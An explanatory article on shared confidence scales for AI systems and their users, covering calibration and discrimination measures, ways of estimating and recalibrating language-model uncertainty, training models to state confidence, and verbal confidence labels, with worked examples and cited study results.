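# Shared confidence scales for AI systems and their users

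## What does it mean for an AI and its user to share a confidence scale?

A shared confidence scale is a set of levels with fixed meanings for stating how likely an AI system and its user are each to be right. It serves people who take advice from an AI but make the final decision themselves, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a lender judging an application. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making. When the person and the AI disagree, the person has to choose one of their answers, and a shared scale would show which is more likely to be right.

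Participants in *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) read some demographic and job information about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Suppose a user reads one such profile and answers no, feeling about 60% sure, while the AI answers yes with a confidence of 90%. She has to decide whose answer to keep.

### The basic terms

In this field, confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. An AI's stated confidence is the number, word or symbol it uses to tell the user how likely its answer is to be right, such as 90%. When a language model writes this as part of its text ("I am 90% sure"), it is called verbalized confidence. Predictive uncertainty is how unsure the model itself is about a particular output. Engineers can measure it in several ways, such as by repeating the question, and the measures can disagree.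 For example, a model might answer yes in seven runs out of ten and still write 95% each time.

The user's 60% is her self-confidence, or how sure she feels. Ma and colleagues use "correctness likelihood" for the probability that a given party, human or AI, is right on a given task. If she feels 60% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets 75 right, her self-confidence is 60% and her correctness likelihood is 75%. Often, self-confidence is the higher of the two. In the experiment behind *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. At the start, they classified about 70% of the images correctly, yet almost half of their estimates were at or below 10%, or at or above 90%.

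Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*. The definition carries over to people unchanged, and Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, apply it to both. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A user who feels 60% sure when she is right and 40% sure when she is wrong discriminates well, even though both numbers are off. (Psychologists call the same property metacognitive sensitivity.)

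Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how far they can depend on the AI. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), researchers on human–AI trust most often use Lee and See's definition, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is whether the person actually follows the AI's answer. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) points out that an experiment recording whether participants follow the AI's advice therefore measures reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that trust, being an attitude, should be measured with questionnaires instead. Trust and reliance do not always match. A lender short of time may accept an answer from a system she hardly trusts, a case that *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses as "reliance without trust". In early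 work on automation, Lee and Moray argued that self-confidence also matters, since someone with moderate trust in a machine may still ignore it because she trusts herself more.

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust calibration is the attempt to match a person's trust to the AI's reliability, either overall or on the case at hand. Only the case at hand matters for the user with the income profile, because she can't decide whether to give up this answer just from knowing that the AI does well in general.

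### Why the larger number can point to the wrong party

Suppose records of earlier profiles show that the AI was right in 70% of the cases where it stated 90% confidence, and the user was right in 75% of the cases where she stated 60%. The AI's stated confidence was 30 points higher than the user's, but its accuracy was 5 points lower.

A user who goes by the stated numbers can do worse than if she had kept her own answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the two parties' mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 cases with this pair of reports, only the AI is right in 0.70 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 175 and only the user is right in 0.30 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 225, so they disagree in 400. A user who always follows the larger number is right in 175 of those 400 cases, or 44%, whereas she would be right in 225, or 56%, if she kept her own answer. She would have no warning of this, because if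 she took the stated numbers at face value, she would expect the AI to be right in about 86% of the disagreements.

The comparison would still have come out backwards if the user had been overconfident too, saying 85% and being right on 75%, because the AI's overconfidence is larger than hers. Errors on both sides are normal. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to state their confidence are mostly overconfident, and Steyvers and Peters describe the same tendency in people and language models given the same task.

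Ma and colleagues describe earlier designs that use a threshold instead of this comparison, encouraging the user to trust the AI above, say, 70% and to doubt it below. They object that these designs ignore the user's own correctness likelihood. If the AI's correctness likelihood on a hard profile is 60% and the user's is 55%, a 70% threshold steers her towards her own answer, which is more likely to be wrong, even if the AI's number is accurate.

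### Labels, display and meaning

A shared confidence scale can mean three things. The AI and its user may choose from the same words or numbers, such as "low, medium, high" or 0 to 100. Their confidence may appear in the same format, for example as two bars of the same design side by side. Or a given rating may correspond to the same rate of correct answers for both, so that 80% of the answers either one rates at 80% are right.

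Only a shared meaning makes the two reports comparable. The user and the AI in the example already share labels, since both use percentages. Drawing the percentages as bars would also give them the same display, but the AI's bar would still be one and a half times as long as the user's. With a shared meaning, the reports would be 70% and 75%, and the user would keep her answer.

An experiment on pairs of people shows how much sharing a scale's labels and display can help without sharing its meaning. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, analysed data from 29 pairs who had to spot which of two brief images contained an odd pattern. Each member moved a marker along a line, up to five steps to either side, with more steps for more confidence, so both had the same labels and display. The researchers then calculated how each pair would have done by always taking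 the surer member's answer. This rule beat the better member working alone when the two had similar ability, but did worse when the weaker member's sensitivity was below roughly 60% of the stronger member's.

Rescaling the ratings to remove personal habits in the use of the line helped similar pairs but slightly harmed dissimilar ones. This was probably because part of the difference in average confidence was real. The better observer ought to have been surer on average, and the rescaling removed some of that difference. Two sets of reports can therefore be made to look alike without meaning the same thing. The pairs' own joint decisions held up better because they tended to follow the member whose confidence was the better guide to correctness. However, these participants were people doing a perceptual task with feedback after every decision, and a user who consults an AI a few times has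 much less evidence for judging whose confidence to follow.

The phrase "shared confidence scale" also appears in this literature on pairs. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, connect it with confidence matching, the tendency of partners' ratings to drift towards each other. They note that without matching, a habitually more confident partner may dominate joint decisions without being right more often. But two partners can agree on how to use the numbers and both be overconfident, in which case they still don't have a shared scale as defined here.

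### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting *n* answers into *M* groups, called bins, according to their confidence, and then comparing average confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

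Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share that are right, and conf is their average confidence. For example, half of 100 answers might have a stated confidence of 90% and the other half 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

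The ECE is 0.10, but this is an average, and the error for a user who sees 90% is 0.20. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. If the answers at 60% had been right 80% of the time, the ECE would be 0.20 with two bins. With a single bin it would be zero, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%.

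A model with a low ECE can also give confidence scores that don't help users tell which answers are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same in every case. A user who knew her own likelihood of being correct could still use that number by keeping her answer whenever her likelihood was above 70%, but all the information about the individual case would come from her.

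This model lacks discrimination. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The constant model scores 0.5, and the 100 answers in the table score about 0.55.

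In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and verbalized confidence from 33 language models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions and found that AUROC varied widely, from 0.498 to 0.806. A model's overall score can hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional questions and 0.485, about chance, on natural science. These breakdowns for single models are exploratory, and many are based on few wrong answers.

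AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it is insufficient for comparing two parties. In an invented example from Cacioli (2026), *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a model with 80% accuracy states 95% whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is 0.16. Cacioli argues that this model is far more useful than a perfectly calibrated one that always states 90%, which is correct for sorting the model's own answers. But suppose a user with a correctness likelihood of 55% sees an answer the model gives at 60%. If she follows the AI because its number is higher, she will be wrong every time, since the model states 60% only when it is wrong. The model's raw numbers first need to be recalibrated using data on past correctness. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes poor calibration, which leads the user to misinterpret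 the score, from zero sensitivity, which leaves the score with no information in it.

### When a shared scale is useful

The scale helps the user choose only if both estimates are accurate, she understands them, and she acts on them.

It is hard to assume that an AI's stated confidence is accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even perfectly calibrated AI confidence can leave a rational user unable to find the best way of deciding, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, because a number that is right on average may be wrong at each level of the user's own confidence. Suppose the AI states 70% confidence on 100 cases and gets 70 right: 25 of the 50 where the user feels sure, and 45 of the 50 where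 she feels unsure. The 70% is then too high when she feels sure and too low when she feels unsure. They propose calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the user's confidence.

When the aim is to teach, inaccurate probabilities can also work better than accurate ones. In the blood-cell experiment, 300 novices practised with a network that was 94% accurate and were later tested without it. Only those who had seen the network's original, overly cautious probabilities, rather than the accurate version, became better calibrated. This result concerns people's later judgments without help, so it is no reason to show inaccurate numbers to a user who must choose between two answers now.

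A user can misunderstand a confidence level even when the numbers are right. They may misread 70% as the AI's general success rate, or as the share of the answer that is correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as an open question which form of confidence non-experts can interpret and use: numbers, categories such as high and low, or behaviour such as asking a clarifying question.

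Even a user who understands the numbers may not act on them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which showing the model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the joint decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a record of agreement with the AI does not show whether the person relied on it or reached the same answer independently. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs the user's own answer from before they saw the AI's.

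## How is a model's uncertainty turned into a probability of being right?

Developers first need a raw signal, a number that tends to be higher when the model is right. For a language model, this signal can come from the probabilities it computes while writing, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, its internal states, or its stated confidence. Developers then use the model's record on past questions to convert the signal into a calibrated probability.

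### Token and sequence probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the *T* tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer *y* to a question *x*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers get low values simply because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of four tokens gets 0.66 and one of twelve tokens gets 0.28. Developers often correct for this by taking the *T*-th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens. This gives 0.9 in both cases.

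The signal needs no extra computation, since the model already produces these probabilities. However, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that outsiders can't access them in many commercial models. The signal is also the probability of a particular wording. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Canberra" 0.4, each wording looks doubtful, although both give the same answer and their probabilities add up to 0.9.

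Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, because the developer can read the probability that the model assigns to each option's letter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on such questions after their initial training on text. Later training, which teaches models to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly, harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. Part of the reason may be that most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so training for high scores rewards guessing.

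### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers agree. This requires only the text of the answers, but taking five samples means generating about five extra answers.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as agreement though the strings differ. If a share *pₖ* of the answers falls in group *k*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*.

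Suppose a model answers a question five times, with "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Canberra, Australia", "Sydney" and "Sydney". These answers have four different wordings, which gives an entropy of 1.33, but only two different meanings, with 60% and 40% of the answers, which gives an entropy of 0.67. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. It describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.67 whether the model shows the user Canberra or Sydney, and it still has to be converted into a probability of being right.

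Wang and Zhang found that checking whether answers imply or contradict each other generally worked better than measuring their overall similarity. A likely reason is that two answers can be almost identical and still give different dates.

This signal's main weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 99 of the trivia questions put to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, with three additional answers to each. DeepSeek Flash repeated its mistake in all three additional answers for four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight.

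### Probes of internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer will be wrong. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, but running it afterwards takes very little compute.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests a probe on a model that got 72.6% of the questions wrong. The probe flagged about 70% of the answers, and 88.9% of those were wrong. It caught 85.6% of all the wrong answers. A classifier that used only surface features of the text flagged 92.5% of the answers, and 75.4% of those were wrong, which is little better than flagging at random.

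A probe learns whatever accompanied errors in its training questions. If that was a difficult topic or an unusual phrasing, the probe can fail when the topic or phrasing changes. Developers also have to train a new probe for each model, because the hidden states of different models don't correspond.

### Verbalized confidence

The method that uses the least compute is to ask the model to write a confidence number after its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. A common variant, called P(True), asks the model in a second request how likely its answer is to be right. Another variant has the model list several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, for example 62% for Canberra, 23% for Sydney and 15% for "none of the above".

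A model produces this number the same way it produces any other text, so the number may reflect a style of communication picked up in training. The number also depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was incorrect. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. Models trained to follow instructions are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense.

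### Why one signal cannot replace another

A model's token probabilities, the agreement among its repeated answers, and its verbalized confidence can differ on a single question without contradicting each other, because they describe different things. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce a particular string of words, agreement measures how stable its answer is, and verbalized confidence is text the model generates.

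In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash answered 90.9% of the questions correctly. The confidence it wrote along with its answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029. When the researchers asked again with P(True), its average confidence was only 77.6% and the ECE rose to 0.133. A correction fitted to the written confidence would make the P(True) values worse or leave them wrong. A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies the confidence signal.

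None of these numbers shows why the model is uncertain. Repeated answers can disagree because the question is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks the fact (epistemic uncertainty). Looking up more information can supply a missing fact, but it won't settle what an ambiguous question meant.

### Recalibration on held-out questions

To convert a raw signal into a probability, a developer collects questions with known answers, records the signal and whether the model was right on each one, and fits a function from the signal to the probability of being right. The questions should be held out of the model's training data. A model tends to do better on questions it has already seen, so a function fitted to those would give probabilities that are too high.

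Temperature scaling adjusts a model's raw confidence with a single number, the temperature. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is right, the method divides the log-odds of the raw confidence, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by the temperature and converts the result back into a probability. A temperature above 1 moves confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away from 0.5. For example, a raw confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. A temperature of 2 reduces this to 1.47, a probability of about 0.81. The same temperature lowers 0.60 only to 0.55. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the recorded pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

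Temperature scaling needs little data because it fits only one number, but it always leaves a raw 50% at 50%. Platt scaling adds an offset, so the new log-odds are *a* times the old ones plus *b*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.6, a raw 95% becomes about 70% and a raw 50% becomes about 35%. Platt scaling also works on scores that are not probabilities, such as entropy.

Isotonic regression can fit any curve in which a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose a model gave raw scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to 50 answers each and got 25, 31 and 29 right. The accuracies are 50%, 62% and 58%, so the last two are in the wrong order. Isotonic regression pools them and assigns 60% to both. It needs more data than methods that assume a particular curve, because with few answers the fitted steps follow chance variation.

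None of these methods helps much with discrimination. Platt scaling with a positive *a* and temperature scaling both preserve the order of the scores, and isotonic regression can change it only by adding ties. Two answers with the same raw score will still have the same score after correction, even if one is right and the other wrong.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach is to train the model itself to state calibrated confidence as part of its text. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that this is possible with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce target confidence levels.

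Guo, Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Their model answers a question, states a confidence *p* and receives a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 95% therefore costs 0.90, while a wrong answer at 30% costs 0.09. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1 - q)p^2 = 2qp - p^2$$

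The expected reward is highest when *p* = *q*, so the model gains most by stating its actual chance of being right. At that point the expected reward is *q*², which also rewards the model for answering more accurately.

In the first evaluation, training lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model could also get a low ECE by stating 35.8% every time, but its Brier score would then be 0.230. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The trained model scored 0.166, down from 0.504 before training, so its confidence must have been higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

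The researchers also compared their method with simpler ones on five sets of factual questions:

| Method | Accuracy (exact match) | ECE | Wrong answers stated above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking again with P(True) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| One temperature for all questions | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Temperature adapted to each question | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
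| Supervised training on a target number | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Supervised training on four levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Temperature scaling halved the ECE but still left most wrong answers above 50% confidence. Supervised training reduced overconfident errors but also lowered accuracy somewhat, and reinforcement learning did best in all three columns. The 3.2% may be too favourable, because another breakdown in the same paper, which also defines overconfident errors as wrong answers stated above 50%, shows them falling from 92.4% of errors to 34.9%.

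The same team trained a second version of the model to insert an uncertainty marker while it is still reasoning. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, it earns 3.5*q* on average with the marker and 7*q* − 2 without it. Using the marker gives a higher average reward when *q* is below about 57%, so the marker works as a confidence scale with two levels.

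Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from formatting. The researchers graded the line where the model was supposed to write its final answer, and the original model wrote that line only 59% of the time, compared with almost 100% after training.

### Matching accuracy and reporting the model's state

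Suppose a model gives the same answer in nine out of ten runs on each of 100 questions, and its usual answer is right on 60 of them. If it states 60% confidence, that matches its accuracy, which *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls factual calibration. Stating 90% would instead match how consistently it gives its usual answer, which the paper calls faithful calibration.

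A user who has to choose between her own answer and the AI's needs the 60%. A faithful number is also useful because it varies with the model's uncertainty from case to case. The model from the previous section that always states 70% has perfect factual calibration, but its number stays the same whether its answers are stable or keep changing.

Liu and colleagues trained models to be more faithful in the following way. The model writes a response and attaches a confidence to each sentence. The researchers estimate the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence from its consistency across repeated samples, and calculate the share of sentences whose stated confidence comes close to that estimate. The model then predicts this share. From the predicted and actual shares, *F*pred and *F*gold, they compute a score for self-assessment:

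$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

During training, the model writes several responses to the same question, and the more faithful ones get more weight. If a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + *Z*. For example, if the stated confidence is faithful in 80% of the sentences, a prediction of 90% gives a factor of 1.99, and a prediction of 20% gives 1.64. The model thus learns most from faithful responses whose faithfulness it predicted accurately, which is the "metacognitive feedback" in the paper's title. Separate rewards cover accuracy, factual calibration and format.

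The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset and tested on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. On a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the factor reached 0.77 with Llama and only 0.51 with Qwen. More accurate models are not necessarily more faithful. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered far more questions correctly than the two small models but scored 0.61 and 0.70 on faithfulness, even with a prompt designed to improve it.

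The two kinds of calibration can also conflict. With Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a Brier score of 0.20 and the metacognitive version gave 0.26, both better than the original 0.33. The score here compares the model's consistency with its accuracy, so the metacognitive version was more faithful, but its consistency was a worse guide to whether it was right than the ordinary version's. A perfectly faithful model would also state high confidence in every mistake it repeats consistently, such as the unanimous errors that Meyer and colleagues found.

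Consistency only estimates a model's state from the outside. Guo, Gu and colleagues examined the hidden states at the point where their model writes its confidence. Before training, these states favoured high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training, they favoured low numbers for many errors, though their overall structure hardly changed. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had, but caution that this does not prove the stated number is the true probability of being right.

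### How the methods compare in 2026

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five samples per question for most of the methods that rely on repetition. These are some of the averages for the three datasets with open-ended questions:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
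| One stated confidence | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, asked once | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over five samples | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, averaged over five samples | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

SteerConf asks for an answer and a confidence under prompts that steer the model towards more or less confidence. It then multiplies the average confidence by measures of how stable the confidence and the answers remained. It separated right from wrong answers best on average, but its numbers were less accurate than those from repeated candidate lists. Asking once for several candidates did about as well as semantic entropy at a fraction of the cost. (The ECE of semantic entropy also depends on how the researchers converted it into a probability, so AUROC is the fairer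 comparison.)

Averaging over several samples can make a well-calibrated confidence score worse. GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of the questions in one reading-comprehension dataset correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.010 when it stated its confidence once. Averaging over five samples raised the ECE to 0.108, probably because a few stray answers lowered a confidence that had been about right.

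Meyer and colleagues found a much larger advantage for stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three additional answers. One reason may be that three additional answers allow only four possible agreement scores, so many right and wrong answers tie. The choice of model may also matter. On the trivia questions in Wang and Zhang, semantic entropy did better than a single stated confidence for the small Qwen3-4B (0.810 against 0.737) but worse for GPT-5-mini (0.708 against 0.787). Stated confidence may become the better signal as models improve and more of their remaining mistakes are ones they repeat consistently, but a handful of models is weak evidence for a trend.

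Meyer and colleagues' figures are also imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors, and they depend heavily on correct labels. When the researchers checked every apparent error by hand, they found that four of DeepSeek Flash's answers and three of Claude Sonnet 5's were right, and they dropped one disputed question. Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. A right answer given at 95% confidence looks like overconfidence if the benchmark counts it as wrong, and labeling mistakes like this can make up a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

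### New topics and long answers

A recalibrated confidence score is reliable for the kind of question the developer fitted it on, but may not be for others. In Wang and Zhang's results, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 82% of the questions about a passage, 48% of the trivia questions and 26% of the questions that require combining several facts. Its expected calibration error (ECE) for a single stated confidence was 0.16, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98%, 96% and 91%, so confidence fell by only about 7 points while accuracy fell by 56. A correction that lowered 98% to 82% on the passage questions would leave confidence far too high on the questions that require combining facts.

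Some evidence suggests that faithfulness carries over to new topics better. The models that Liu and colleagues trained with metacognitive feedback on one dataset scored above 0.80 on all ten datasets. Ordinary reinforcement learning was less dependable. Qwen3-8B trained that way scored 0.75 on the kind of question it had practised but 0.20 on a test about hallucinations. However, even when a model faithfully reports 90% confidence, its accuracy at that level can differ between topics, so a developer who moves a system to a new topic has to check it against new questions with known answers. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 80 of 100 answers at one confidence level are right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

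Long answers are also harder to rate, because a biography with twenty claims is rarely entirely right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it an open problem how to define confidence and correctness for such text. A single number for the whole answer can make it seem more or less reliable than it is. If each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%, even though most of the text is reliable.

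The usual remedy is to give each claim or sentence its own confidence. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim, and checked the claims against the people's Wikipedia articles. The articles supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, though one of those five had a confidence of at least 90%. Five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate, and collecting more takes careful work. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the claims, and had to correct 15 of the 20 it marked as contradicted.

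## How is that probability turned into a stated confidence level?

Suppose recalibration gives an answer a 79% chance of being right. The developer could show the user "79%", a phrase such as "very good chance", or both. A confidence scale settles this in advance by fixing the levels and the cut points between them. The model can then pick a level, or ordinary software can look up the level that matches the recalibrated probability.

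### From a report of 100 to a label

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed a model its earlier answer and asked it to rate the answer's chance of being right on a scale of ten verbal levels, each covering ten percentage points.

| Level | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| No chance | 0–10% |
| Really unlikely | 10–20% |
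| Chances are slight | 20–30% |
| Unlikely | 30–40% |
| Less than even | 40–50% |
| Better than even | 50–60% |
| Likely | 60–70% |
| Very good chance | 70–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 90–100% |

Each label stands for a fixed range of probabilities, so the scale could also express a user's chance of being right. Neighbouring ranges share an end point, so a developer needs a rule for which label to give a value such as exactly 80%.

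Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Taken at face value, a report of 100 becomes "Almost certain", but the model's 79% accuracy corresponds to "Very good chance", two levels lower. A user with a correctness likelihood of 85% would report "Highly likely", which is between the two, so she would give up her answer if the model reported "Almost certain" and keep it if the model reported "Very good chance".

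The corrected label is also uncertain. The 79% is an average over three datasets, on which Gemini was right 83%, 79% and 75% of the time when it reported 100. With a separate correction for each dataset, the first would get "Highly likely" and the other two "Very good chance". The average is based on roughly 2,100 reports, so it has a margin of error of about two points either way, enough to cross the 80% cutoff between those labels. A phrase alone doesn't show how close the probability is to a cutoff, which is a good reason to include the number next to it.

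### What models report on different scales

Dai and Wang studied whether the scale itself changes how informative a model's confidence reports are. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU), 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each model answered and then rated its confidence as a whole number. The prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty.

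The models mostly used a few values on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often, on 42.1% of the questions, and was right on 85% of those.

This clustering makes the choice of bins matter even more for the expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, bins of equal width gave an ECE of 0.082, while bins holding equal numbers of answers gave 0.051 for the same reports. When the model reported confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, the two figures were much closer, at 0.054 and 0.048.

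To compare scales, Dai and Wang used meta-d′, a measure of discrimination. They first choose a cut-off for high confidence, at 90% or 95% of the scale. *H* is the share of right answers above the cut-off, and *F* is the share of wrong answers above it. Then

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers get high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. If the two shares are equal, it is 0 and the confidence carries no information. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, the corresponding measure for the task itself, which allows for some tasks being harder than others. A value of 1 means that the model's confidence captures all the information available from the task.

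These are the averages over the six models and a seventh, Llama 3 8B, which the researchers added for this comparison only:

| Scale | Meta-d′ | Metacognitive efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

Every model had its highest efficiency on the 0–20 scale and its lowest meta-d′ on the 0–5 scale. Switching from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised efficiency modestly, by between 0.03 (GPT-5.2) and 0.08 (Llama 3 8B). It also improved calibration, with ECE falling from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. The models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the scale mainly affected their confidence.

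A likely reason for the 0–20 scale's advantage is that models favour round numbers. On MMLU, 94.2% of GPT-5.2's reports on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five, compared with 61.3% on the 0–20 scale. A model that would write 95 by default on the 0–100 scale has to write 19 to report the same confidence on the 0–20 scale, where 18 and 20 are just as easy to write.

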